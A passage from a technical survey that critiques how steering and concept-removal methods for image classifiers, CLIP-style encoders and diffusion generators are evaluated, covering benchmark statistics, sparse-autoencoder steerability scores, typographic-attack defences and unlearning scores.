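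The result for a random direction is nearly as easy to predict. A random direction is equally likely to point any way in the 768-dimensional space of h, so projecting it out removes 1/768 of h's squared length on average, or about 0.13%. An edit this small should change very few labels, so the disparity should again be near 1, with almost no damage. This control mainly checks that the code works and that the classifier isn't so fragile that any edit flips its answers.

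A stricter control would remove a meaningless direction that accounts for a realistic share of the variation between images. One can be made by splitting a set of clean photographs into two random halves and taking the difference between their averages. Chance differences are largest along the directions in which the photographs vary most, so this direction usually accounts for much more than 1/768 of the variation. Kim and colleagues used random image sets in a similar way to check concept vectors. If removing such a direction also recovered some of the cats, the recovery from removing the watermark direction couldn't be attributed entirely to the watermark.

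### Eight cats and six goldfish

SwordBench tests each class on 50 photographs, all that ImageNet's validation set has per class. SigLIP's 16-point loss on cats therefore amounts to eight photographs, and its 12-point loss on goldfish to six. One photograph changes the disparity by 0.125 for cats and 0.17 for goldfish.

These steps are visible in the published numbers. On goldfish, several methods score 0.15, 0.49 or 0.66 with no variation between runs, which is close to one, three and four photographs out of six. The small gaps may come from rounding. On cats, the difference in means scores 0.11, or about one photograph out of eight. LAT's 0.04 ± 0.06 is consistent with missing one cat in two of the five runs and none in the other three. On this backbone, then, LAT's lead over the difference in means amounts to one cat in three of the five runs.

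The "±" covers two standard errors over five random seeds. A seed affects choices such as which 500 training pairs the team draws. The 50 test photographs stay the same across seeds, and the classifier probably does too, since a retrained one would be unlikely to lose the same number of cats every time. An interval of ± 0.00 means only that the same number of photographs failed in each run. If we treat the eight lost cats as a sample from all the cats that the word would mislead, one failure in eight gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 0 to 0.53. Three failures in eight, roughly the SVM's result, give 0.09 to 0.76.

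Variation across seeds also doesn't reflect the choice of words. Ten classes allow 90 pairings of a photograph's class with a wrong class name, and the team picked two with large losses. If they measured those losses on the same 50 photographs, part of each loss is probably due to chance, and the losses would probably be smaller on new photographs.

Because all the methods steer the same photographs, a paired test is the natural way to compare two methods. The test counts only the photographs that exactly one method gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these photographs is equally likely to favor either one. The two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.063 if there are five and all favor the same method, and 2/2⁶ = 0.031 if there are six. It therefore takes at least six such photographs to show a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. With six lost goldfish, one method would have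 to recover all of them and the other none to reach that threshold. On cats with SigLIP, even LAT and the SVM differ by only about three photographs, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

CLIP's results are much firmer. Its 42-point loss on cats amounts to 21 photographs. LAT recovered all of them, while the SVM recovered only about four, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

The number of photographs a test needs depends on the gap between the two methods and on how much their failures overlap. Suppose the word lowers accuracy by 16 points and the methods have true disparities of 0.1 and 0.2, so that they fail on 1.6% and 3.2% of all the marked photographs. If the better method fails only where the other one also fails, 1.6% of the photographs separate them, and a test needs about 500 photographs for an 80% chance of finding at least six that do. If the two methods never fail on the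 same photograph, the worse method succeeds on some photographs where the better one fails, and the number needed rises to about 1,500. Telling 0.1 from 0.4 takes roughly 170 to 270.

SwordBench already has 1,300 images per class for training and validation, and could set aside 500 of them for testing. It could also print each of the nine wrong names on a separate copy of every test photograph, but the nine copies would not be independent, so the analysis would have to treat them as a group.

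### From planted watermarks to natural shortcuts

The planted words have a much stronger effect than the shortcut that inspired them. Li and colleagues tested the same size of CLIP model without extra training, and their watermark lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. SwordBench's 42 points come from one selected class and a classifier that had learned to rely on the text, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that few natural watermarks would matter as much. Printed words are known to mislead CLIP even without such training. Li and colleagues also found that their watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on real cartons by 12 points, but this is limited evidence of a natural shortcut because the class has 50 test photographs and the gain amounts to six of them.

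A planted cue may also be one that models wouldn't otherwise have learned. Some carton photographs have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom-right corner as well as the central watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that a classifier is unlikely to use these, because the usual preprocessing crops the corners away. *MiMu* (2025) objects more broadly that nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a model will learn in training, yet researchers who plant a shortcut and divide the images to match it assume they already know. *MiMu* trains on natural images instead and uses generated ones only for testing.

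This objection is weaker against SwordBench because steering by projection requires someone to have already named the concept to remove, and planting a known concept is a fair way to test whether removal works. The difference between planted and real watermarks matters more. In SwordBench, the same program prints the training and test watermarks, whereas real ones vary in font, size and position. *MiMu* prints its watermarks in several styles. Computing the direction v from one style and testing it on another would show whether v represents the word or only one way of printing it.

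A planted word has no connection to the rest of the picture, which is its biggest difference from a natural concept. When SwordBench computes its directions, "husky" is equally likely to appear on a tractor or a pizza. Moustaches are not equally likely on all kinds of faces, and removing the difference in means did far more damage on faces than with printed words. Low damage on ImageNet-W is therefore poor evidence about natural concepts. The recovery scores may carry over better to watermarks and other overlays, which are also added on top of a finished picture, than to beards.

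Researchers can also plant a concept that is missing from some images and wrong on others. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) put small symbols on chest X-rays to stand for the diagnosis. In training, 90% of the images had symbols, and the symbols were right on 90% of those. It then used two test sets, one with the symbol on patients who had the condition and one with it on patients who didn't. A model that relies on the symbols does very well on the first and very badly on the second. If SwordBench tested both cases, an edit that merely favours "cat" would fail, because successful steering would have to lower accuracy where the word is right and raise it where the word is wrong, until both match accuracy on the clean images.

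One could go further and print "husky" mostly on outdoor photographs, compute the directions from unpaired images, and use the clean originals only for scoring. The concept would then be entangled with the scenery, much as a moustache is with gender, but the clean originals would still provide the right answer for every image.

Natural images also tend to contain several shortcuts at once. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a network learned to recognise birds from photographs with two planted cues, a background and a watermark. Training it against the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where the watermark was misleading. Training it against the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where the background was misleading. Steering a trained classifier can't cause quite the same problem, because its weights stay fixed and it can't learn to rely more on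 the other cue. But once steering has removed the watermark's influence, the label depends on the remaining evidence, including the background. SwordBench adds only one cue to each photograph, so it can't show how often this happens.

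## Output changes measured in image encoders

SwordBench scores steering by whether labels become right or wrong. Joseph and colleagues also measured how far CLIP's output moves, and towards which words, when they turn up one sparse autoencoder feature. This measurement needs no correct labels, so they could test thousands of features.

### Steerability over a vocabulary

The team trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features, or 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a token's vector. To test a feature, they set it to a fixed value s in every patch of an image and used zero-shot classification to get a probability for each of 5,000 words.

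Let p be a word's probability before the change and q its probability afterwards. The feature's *steerability* is the average over images of

Σ (q − p)²,

where the sum runs over the 5,000 words. (The published formula leaves out the sum, but the property that the team derives from it requires one.) Suppose a feature moves all the probability onto n words in equal shares, and those words had almost none before. Each word adds (1/n)², so the score is n · (1/n)² = 1/n. A feature that makes CLIP answer "dragon" for every image scores 1. If it splits the probability equally between "dragon" and "lizard", it scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and with ten words it scores 0.10.

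Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which means it concentrates the probability on fewer than about ten words. At layer 11 with s = 150, 11% of features passed (1,322 of 12,000). About 100 of these put all the probability on a single word.

They also counted how many of the 5,000 words steering could reach, using a higher threshold whose value they don't report. Steering a sample of a quarter of the features at layer 11 reached about 11% of the words (550). Steering a quarter of the neurons (the individual numbers in the vector) reached only 1% (50).

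This comparison favours features mainly because there are so many of them. A quarter of the features is about 12,000, while a quarter of the neurons is 192, so there is one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular word still benefits from the larger choice. A sample of 12,000 random directions might also reach many words, and testing such a sample would show how much the autoencoder contributes beyond providing more directions.

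### What the score misses

A high score doesn't mean that the feature has one meaning. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores 0.5, the same as one that promotes two near-synonyms equally. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a second score, the average distance of the promoted words' vectors from the mean of the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. This seems unlikely to help, because they assume that the word vectors have length 1 and a mean near zero, which would put every word about 1 from the mean and give every feature a score of about 1. The length of the weighted average of the promoted words' vectors would work better, since it is nearly 1 for near-synonyms and 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a benchmark based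 on a large user study to evaluate whether a feature has a single meaning.

A feature that would be useful for steering can also score badly because the vocabulary has no word for what it represents. The team suspects this happened with one feature whose ten most promoted words included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "shell". These words are clearly related, but the probability never concentrated on one of them.

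The score counts falls in probability as well as rises. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and steering spreads that probability thinly over thousands of words, the fall alone adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the score. That is well above the threshold, even though the feature doesn't promote any particular word. Most features scored below 0.10, which suggests that such cases were rare here. They could matter more with a shorter word list, where the starting probabilities are higher.

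The most serious problem is the size of the edit. Joseph and colleagues chose s = 150 because larger values changed nothing further. CLIP rescales its vectors inside the network, so once one feature is large enough, the original image has little effect on the result. For example, if two images have h = (3, 4) and h = (−2, 7), adding 150 times the direction (1, 0) gives (153, 4) and (148, 7), which become (1.00, 0.03) and (1.00, 0.05) when scaled to length 1. Two quite different images now have almost the same representation, and it may be one that no natural image produces.

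The count of 1,322 therefore describes which words the feature directions point to when they overwhelm the image. It doesn't show that steering could make a photographed lizard slightly more dragon-like without changing the rest of the picture. The team plots probabilities over the whole range of strengths for a few features. Plotting every feature this way, and marking its largest value on real photographs, would show how many can be steered within their normal range.

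### Hair colour and backgrounds

The accuracy tests only set features to zero, so they don't involve extreme values. The CelebA and Waterbirds tasks were the same as in SwordBench, with blond hair as the shortcut in CelebA and the background as the shortcut in Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues selected the features whose average value was higher by some margin when the shortcut was present, and removed them from one layer at a time. They chose the margin on validation images under two rules. Under the strict rule, they sought to raise both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed rule allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%.

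The table gives the best worst-group accuracy at any layer, in percent. Neurons and random features serve as controls.

| Task and rule | No steering | Selected features | Selected neurons | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78 | 81.11 (layers 7 and 8) | 78.89 | 77.78 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78 | 86.67 (layer 9) | 80.56 | 78.89 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43 | 24.61 (layer 2) | 22.43 | 22.43 |
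| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43 | 36.60 (layer 5) | 22.43 | 22.59 |

Overall accuracy didn't fall, and in the two relaxed cases it rose from 92.78% to 94.72% on CelebA and from 68.81% to 70.07% on Waterbirds. The random controls show that deleting features at random doesn't produce these gains.

Some of the gains are small. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, so the strict rule corrected six of them and the relaxed rule 16. Of the 642 waterbirds on land, the strict rule corrected 14 and the relaxed rule 91. The table reports the best of up to five autoencoders per layer, which gave the features more chances to do well than the neurons. This selection could explain the features' lead on CelebA under the strict rule, which is only four photographs. It can't plausibly explain the relaxed rule's 91 corrections on Waterbirds, although the steered model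 still mislabels nearly two-thirds of the waterbirds on land.

The paper's summary table makes one result look better than it was. For layer 2 on Waterbirds under the strict rule, it lists 71.95% overall and 24.61% in the worst group, but these figures come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that reached 71.95% overall lowered the worst group to 21.65%.

### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack adds a written word to a picture so that CLIP labels the picture with that word instead of the object shown. SwordBench's printed watermarks are one example. Joseph and colleagues also selected their features with software-printed words, but they tested on three collections of photographs of real written text, which better tests whether the features represent writing in general.

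They removed 495 features, about 1% of the total, from the last layer. They compared this with a defence that trains an extra token and inserts it before the class name in the text prompt, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). The two methods can be used together because the extra token changes the text side and removing features changes the image side. The table gives accuracy in percent.

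| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Trained prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Removing features | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

On its own, removing features beats the prefix only on PAINT, and only by a point, so the claim of state-of-the-art performance depends mostly on combining the two. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

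*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that process written text. It ranked CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much of their attention falls on written text. The team then switched heads off one by one, keeping each change that helped against attacks, until accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by about one percentage point. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet-100 photographs with added words. The team also varied these heads' attention to the image patches. As that attention decreased, the correct object became more probable and the written word less probable. This gradual response is stronger evidence that the heads carry the text than a single comparison of on and off.

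*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies text-reading attention heads without class labels. One clue is that features in these heads respond to pictures that look nothing alike except for the writing in them. Redirecting the heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. A second version intervenes only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text, so it does not affect most clean images.

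These edits to the image encoder probably all make CLIP worse at reading text, an ability that ordinary photographs of objects hardly test. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. Tests on shop signs or packaging, where the text is often the best clue, would measure this loss directly.

### Steering without a named concept

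In all the tests above, someone chooses a feature or shortcut to steer. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead steers each image along its own active features, without labels. Its method, Visual Sparse Steering, multiplies the values of the active features by a factor such as 1.5, computes the resulting change in the autoencoder's reconstruction, and adds a multiple of that change to h.

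The algebra simplifies because decoding is linear. If m is roughly the average representation and e is the reconstruction minus h, the result before rescaling to the original length is

h + α(h − m) + αe.

When the autoencoder is accurate, e is small, and the method pushes each image away from the average image. Suppose an image has the vector h = (3, 4), the average image has m = (1, 4), and two classes have the text vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Before steering, CLIP picks the second class because 4 is larger than 3. The average image has the same second coordinate, though, so the 4 doesn't distinguish this image from the average. With α = 1, steering changes h to (5, 4), and CLIP picks the first class.

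The best settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, give α = 1.05. The vector h + 1.05(h − m) has the same direction as h − 0.51m, so subtracting about half the average representation m from h should have nearly the same effect without an autoencoder. The main comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it can't show how much the sparse features contribute.

The method raised zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.96% to 68.08% with the better of two CLIP models, and gains on two other datasets were between 0.9 and 1.8 points. Replacing h with its reconstruction usually lowered accuracy, in one case from 56.64% to 36.33%. Steering can also lower accuracy if the autoencoder reconstructs the images badly. With a single autoencoder trained on three datasets, steering reduced accuracy on aircraft photographs, which were not in the training data, from 24.87% to 18.57%. The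 team therefore skips steering whenever the reconstruction error is too large, which brought accuracy back to 24.87% by leaving almost every aircraft photograph unsteered.

These gains are evidence that steering improves the task, but poor evidence of control over a named concept, because no concept was specified. Accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, mostly because CLIP stopped misclassifying them as lawn mowers. The edit may have strengthened something specific to tractors or weakened what all the images have in common, and we can't tell which from the accuracy. Testing control would require choosing a concept in advance, amplifying only its features, and checking that the output changes as predicted.

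In an appendix experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues averaged the features of ten images per class and steered each test image towards its true class, which raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 97.5%. Because the method was given the right answers, this figure is better read as how often steering towards a class produces that class when the image really shows it. Steering the same images towards wrong classes would show how easily the vector overrides the image content. It would also show whether steering towards "beetle" often produces "cockroach", which might happen because those two class directions have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

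### Which layer to edit

Visual Sparse Steering works best when it edits only the last layer. On CIFAR-100, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured 68.08% accuracy when steering the last layer, 65.72% with the last two, and 59.36% with the last three, which is 4.6 points worse than no steering. They suggest that the changes compound as they pass through the network. But editing more layers also adds more steering in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing only the third-to-last layer, or making smaller edits at each layer, would work.

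Joseph and colleagues edited one layer at a time and got their best results earlier in the network. For Waterbirds under the relaxed rule, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% at layer 5 but stayed below 25% from layer 8 onwards. For blond hair, the best layer was 9. They suggest that a diffuse concept, such as a background, is easiest to separate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, while a local concept, such as hair colour, is easiest to separate in later ones. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only two concepts, and on CelebA under the strict rule, the results for layers 4 to 11 differ by at most four photographs.

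Hufe and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the class token at each layer. They found that information about the object in an image builds up gradually, while information about a word written in the image appears abruptly in the second half of the network. Editing the class token in the first few layers would therefore remove little information about the word. The best layer to edit seems to depend on the concept and the kind of edit, and a result from one layer may not carry over to another.

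### Steering with trained layers

*Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerViT, which lets a user steer an image encoder by typing a prompt such as "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples". Unlike the interventions above, it uses no concept direction or steering vector. It adds new layers to a frozen encoder, usually DINOv2. These layers have 21 million parameters and need substantial training before anyone can use the method. They learn to find the described object from 2.28 million pairs of images and descriptions.

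Its tests are still relevant because they measure both steerability and the drawbacks of steering. To test steerability, the researchers took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene and used an image editor to make five versions of each photograph, each with one of five objects added. For example, given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the model has to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 edited kitchens. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. DINOv2 scored 43.7%, because it mostly matches the overall scene, while SteerViT scored 96.0%. When the prompt named the wrong object, SteerViT's score dropped by 48.3 points, to about DINOv2's level. The improvement therefore depends on the words in the prompt and not just on the extra training.

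This test also penalises an edit that overrides the image. All the kitchens receive the same prompt, so if the prompt replaced the picture, every kitchen would have the same representation and the model would score at chance. The vocabulary test by Joseph and colleagues instead gives a perfect score to an edit that replaces the picture with one word.

To measure retained quality, Ruthardt and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the steered representations. Average accuracy on three fine-grained tasks was 87.7%, compared with 89.0% for plain DINOv2, while a score for outlining objects rose from 53.7 to 55.4. However, the prompts in these tests were relevant to the task, such as "dog" for telling dog breeds apart. SwordBench's measure of collateral damage is closer to testing dog breed classification with the prompt "sofa", which could show a much larger loss. Users can weaken the steering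 by scaling down the new layers' output. At 60% of full strength, the representations were slightly better than the original DINOv2's on these quality tests and still highly steerable.

The team also tried adding the text only after the encoder's last layer, which is closer to where SwordBench makes its edits. With DINOv2, retrieval fell only from 96.0% to 93.3%, but on a harder test that required distinguishing a particular mug or shoe from similar ones, the score fell from 58.1 to 36.6. The effect also depends on the backbone. With SigLIP, the same change lowered retrieval from 91.3% to 75.4%. An edit at the end of the network may be enough to bring out an object the encoder already represents well, but it can't recover details that earlier layers have discarded.

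## Pictures from steered image generators

A person or a model has to judge whether a picture from a steered image generator shows the intended change, such as the removal of a dog or the addition of a style, whereas a steered classifier's label is either right or wrong. The judge is usually another neural network, so the results depend partly on what that network responds to, as they do with an LLM judge.

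### Choosing a layer, a step and a strength

A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each denoising step, its network estimates how much of the current image is noise, and a small program removes part of it. The number of steps is fixed, and ranges from 1 to 100 in the studies below. The text prompt influences every step, often through cross-attention blocks, in which each position in the image takes in information from the words.

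The whole network runs at every step, so a tester has to choose which steps and which layer to edit, and how strongly. The effects build up across steps, so the same strength can be too weak over 4 steps and ruin the picture over 100. This makes strengths from different studies hard to compare.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, removed concepts from Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. To find the right layers, they switched off one cross-attention block at a time and checked how the picture changed. Switching off one block damaged objects most, and switching off the next almost erased the style. They also tried to recognise concepts from the activations at each step. Styles became recognisable from about the 30th of 100 steps, later than objects.

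They edit a 16 × 16 grid of positions at each of 100 steps, which is up to 25,600 vectors per image, whereas SwordBench edits one.

### What the scores measure

| Score | What it measures | How a bad edit can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detection | Share of pictures in which a trained classifier finds the target | If the aim is removal, by making pictures unrecognisable |
| CLIP similarity | Cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and a text | By adding anything CLIP associates with the text, including the written word |
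| Distance from the unedited picture | How much the edit changed the picture | By changing nothing |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | How far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a reference set | By producing good pictures of the wrong things |
| Human preference | How often people choose the steered picture over another | By making a prettier picture without the concept |

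FID runs the generated pictures and a set of reference pictures through an image classifier called Inception and compares the means and covariances of its activations. With a single activation, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. If the generated pictures have mean 5 and standard deviation 2 and the reference pictures have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Lower is better. FID ignores the prompts, so a generator that drew cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats could have an excellent FID.

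RIEBench, a benchmark from *One-Step is Enough* (2024), combines two of these scores, and a method has to do well on both. It generates a source picture and a target picture from different prompts, copies sparse autoencoder features from an object's region in the source into the target, and varies how many it copies. CLIP similarity to the edit prompt measures whether the intended change appeared. LPIPS, a distance between two pictures' activations in a vision network, measures how far the result has moved from the original. LPIPS can't separate the requested change from unwanted ones, though, so editing a large object will raise it even if the background doesn't change.

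### Removing objects and styles

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators. It covers 20 objects in 50 artistic styles and comes with a version of Stable Diffusion trained to draw them and classifiers trained to recognise them. If the target is "dog", *unlearning accuracy* is the share of pictures from dog prompts that the classifier doesn't label as dogs. *In-domain retention* is the classification accuracy on the other objects, and *cross-domain retention* is the classification accuracy on the styles.

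A generator that drew the same grey square for every prompt would do very well on unlearning accuracy. If the object classifier has 20 labels, it assigns the square one of them, which is wrong for the other 19 objects. Averaged over all 20 removal targets, unlearning accuracy is 95%, while in-domain retention is about 5% and cross-domain retention is about 2%.

Cywiński and Deja compared their method with nine others, whose scores they took from the published UnlearnCanvas results. The table shows six of the ten methods. SalUn, ESD and CA fine-tune the generator, UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, and SEOT removes the concept from the encoded prompt. All figures except FID are percentages.

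| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 62 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 66 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182 |
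| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 62 |

UCE has the highest score for removing objects, but the grey square would score higher. After UCE removes one object, the classifiers recognise only 39% of the others and 35% of the styles, so much of its score probably comes from damaging pictures in general. CA has the best FID, but more than half of its pictures still show the object it was supposed to remove.

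SAeUron has the highest average over the six percentages, 94.0 against 92.4 for SalUn. Its lead comes entirely from the style scores. On the three object scores, SalUn averages 94.3 and SAeUron 90.0, and five of the nine other methods remove objects more often than SAeUron does. On these figures, SalUn is the better choice for removing an object.

SAeUron uses sparse autoencoders with 20,480 features, 32 of them active at each position. To choose which features to edit, it scores each one by its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept minus its share on pictures without the concept. For example, a feature with 6% of the activation on pictures of dogs and 1% on all other pictures scores 0.05. At each step, the method edits one feature for styles and an average of 1.9 for objects.

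Wherever a chosen feature is above its usual value, SAeUron makes it negative instead of setting it to zero. It multiplies the feature by its average on pictures with the concept and then by a negative number. If a feature has value 2, its average is 1.5 and the negative number is −5, the new value is −15. This pushes the picture away from the concept, much as adding a large negative multiple of the concept's direction would. Cywiński and Deja tuned the negative number separately for each object, from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats, so the object results are for a method adjusted to each target in advance.

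The main results also concern concepts that the autoencoders saw in training. An autoencoder trained on half of the styles removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises SAeUron for training without labels, which can spread a concept over several features. SAEmnesia uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature, and reports that this cuts the search for settings by 96.67%. Since SAeUron already edits fewer than two features per object on average, the spreading may be a smaller problem than the need for tuning.

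A classifier can also understate how well a method removes an object. Cywiński and Deja attacked their own method with prompts optimised to bring the object back, and unlearning accuracy fell sharply, but the object was still missing from the example pictures. Nothing had replaced it, so the classifier's labels became almost random. If a random label has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the target, at least one of 40 independent attempts will match it 87% of the time.

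As a check, they measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name. It rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after a successful one. This supports their explanation, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to pictures that do contain the object. Giving the classifier a "none of these" option would address the problem more directly.

Steering takes less storage than fine-tuning here. The fine-tuned models in the comparison take about 4 GB each, and every removed concept needs its own, whereas SAeUron's autoencoders take 0.2 GB and work for all the concepts. But anyone who has the generator's weights can run it without the autoencoders, so this kind of removal is useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers and much less useful to one that publishes the weights.

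### Adding a style by degrees

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) used a method called Linear-AcT to steer two image generators, a 4-step version of SDXL and FLUX.1 Schnell. Linear-AcT learns how each activation's distribution differs between two sets of prompts. Suppose an activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary prompts, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on prompts asking for a cyberpunk style. If both distributions are normal, the method learns the rule a → 2a + 1, which turns the first into the second. An activation of 3 becomes 7, whereas adding the difference in means would give 6.

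A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the activation moves, so λ = 0.5 turns the 3 into 5. The method edits many layers at every step and learns the rules in layer order, so that the rules for later layers account for the edits in earlier ones.

The team learned six styles from 2,048 photo captions, with and without style words added, and tested them on 512 new captions. To detect the style, they used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier with two options, "A picture of a {style}" and "A picture of something". They also measured each picture's CLIP similarity to the original caption to check whether the content was preserved. On SDXL at full strength, the share of pictures with the style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the caption.

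A made-up example shows why the second score is needed. The caption is "a cat on a laptop", the style is cyberpunk, and the numbers are CLIP similarities.

| Picture | "Cyberpunk" | "Something" | Original caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered cat | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Cat in neon light | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Neon noise without a cat | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

CLIP typically multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, so the probability of "cyberpunk" is 12% for the first picture, 98% for the second and over 99.9% for the third. The noise therefore gets the best target score, and only the last column shows that the cat is gone.

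The last column can also mislead, because even an unrelated picture has some similarity to a caption. If unrelated pictures score 0.14, a fall from 0.30 to 0.24 keeps 80% of the original score but only 63% of the distance between an unrelated picture and a good match. Rodríguez and colleagues help by marking the region of their graphs where pictures have lost their content. Some of the fall is also legitimate, since the caption doesn't mention the style.

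ITI-C, a rival method that adds a linear classifier's direction, gave a result close to the third row. At its best-scoring strength on SDXL, it had the strongest effect on a picture of a fire engine, but its art nouveau version was noisy. Rodríguez and colleagues also found by looking at the pictures that ITI-C tended to exaggerate styles and distort content, despite its good scores. They left out AurA because it produced noisy images. In SwordBench, AurA did little damage on faces, which suggests that a method can be safe for a classifier's final vector and still unsuitable inside a generator. But the two tests use AurA differently, since the original method weakens individual neurons instead of projecting out a direction.

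Linear-AcT learns to imitate examples that come from prompts with style words, so its main advantage over prompting is control over the amount of style. SDXL's guidance setting, which controls how closely a picture follows the prompt, is a poor substitute because low values remove the content along with the style.

In a second test, the prompts said that something was absent, as in "a pink elephant cannot be seen anywhere", which often makes generators draw it. Linear-AcT removed the elephant more effectively than ITI-C while keeping more of the rest of the picture. It still failed in some cases, as when a white bear remained in FLUX's pictures. The team also shows examples in which negative prompts, a separate list of things to avoid, failed to remove the elephant, but the main prompt in those examples still mentions it. A user could delete the mention or have a language model do it, and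 a fair comparison would include this option.

### When the scorer shares a model with the steering

Rodríguez and colleagues use CLIP for both the style score and the content score, and SDXL processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP associates a word with the wrong thing, the error could therefore affect the picture and its score in the same way.

Suppose we measure how clearly a picture shows an elephant and how much wrinkled grey texture it has. On these two properties, CLIP's vector for "elephant" is (0.8, 0.6), because the texture often comes with elephants. An edit that raises the texture by 1 and adds no elephant raises the dot product with CLIP's vector by 0.6. If another scorer's vector is (1, 0), its score doesn't change. A steering direction computed from CLIP will include the texture, and the added texture will then raise the picture's CLIP score. Written words in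 the picture could have the same effect, as typographic attacks on CLIP show.

FLUX is a partial check because the team gave it prompts through a different text encoder, T5. Its style scores also rose, so a shared text encoder can't explain the whole effect. But CLIP still scored the pictures, so a classifier trained separately on the six styles would be a better test.

The problem is worse with UnCLIP, a generator that takes CLIP's representation of an image and draws a new image from it. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, steered it by editing the representation in CLIP's image encoder. The edited representation guides every denoising step, so there is no particular step to choose for steering. If CLIP then scored the picture, a high score might only mean that the generator had reproduced the edited representation.

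Kulkarni and colleagues scored the pictures with DINOv2 instead, but for a different reason. UnCLIP sometimes returns noisy images, and they didn't trust an image-text score on those. For each feature, they found the 16 images that activate it most and calculated the average DINOv2 similarity between these and the steered picture. This is more independent than using CLIP, but not fully so, because the features used to choose the 16 images come from CLIP's activations.

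Their method starts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder and deletes the features that are hardest to interpret or steer. It then adds features for user-named concepts that the remaining features don't cover. To test a feature, the team sets it to 50 and sets all the others either to zero or to their values for a blank white image.

The DINOv2 score rose from 0.642 to 0.659 in the first case and from 0.654 to 0.664 in the second, an average gain of 2.1%. The 14.5% improvement in the paper's abstract also averages in two vision-language models, whose gains were much larger. Part of any gain is also automatic, because the team deletes features with low steerability scores and then reports the average steerability of the rest.

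It's hard to tell how much a 2.1% gain matters. The team scales its scores between 0 and 1. If they converted cosine similarities from the range −1 to 1, then 0.642 and 0.659 correspond to cosines of 0.284 and 0.318, and the same gain is 12%. Comparing each steered picture with the 16 images for a randomly chosen feature would provide a baseline. If those scores averaged 0.63, a score of 0.642 would indicate almost no control, whereas an average of 0.3 would mean both methods work well.

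This test also starts from almost nothing, with no original picture to preserve. It shows whether a feature can produce its concept, but not whether the feature could add a staircase to a photograph of a hall without changing the rest of the hall. The team's examples include failures, and ordinary autoencoder features often produced noisy pictures.

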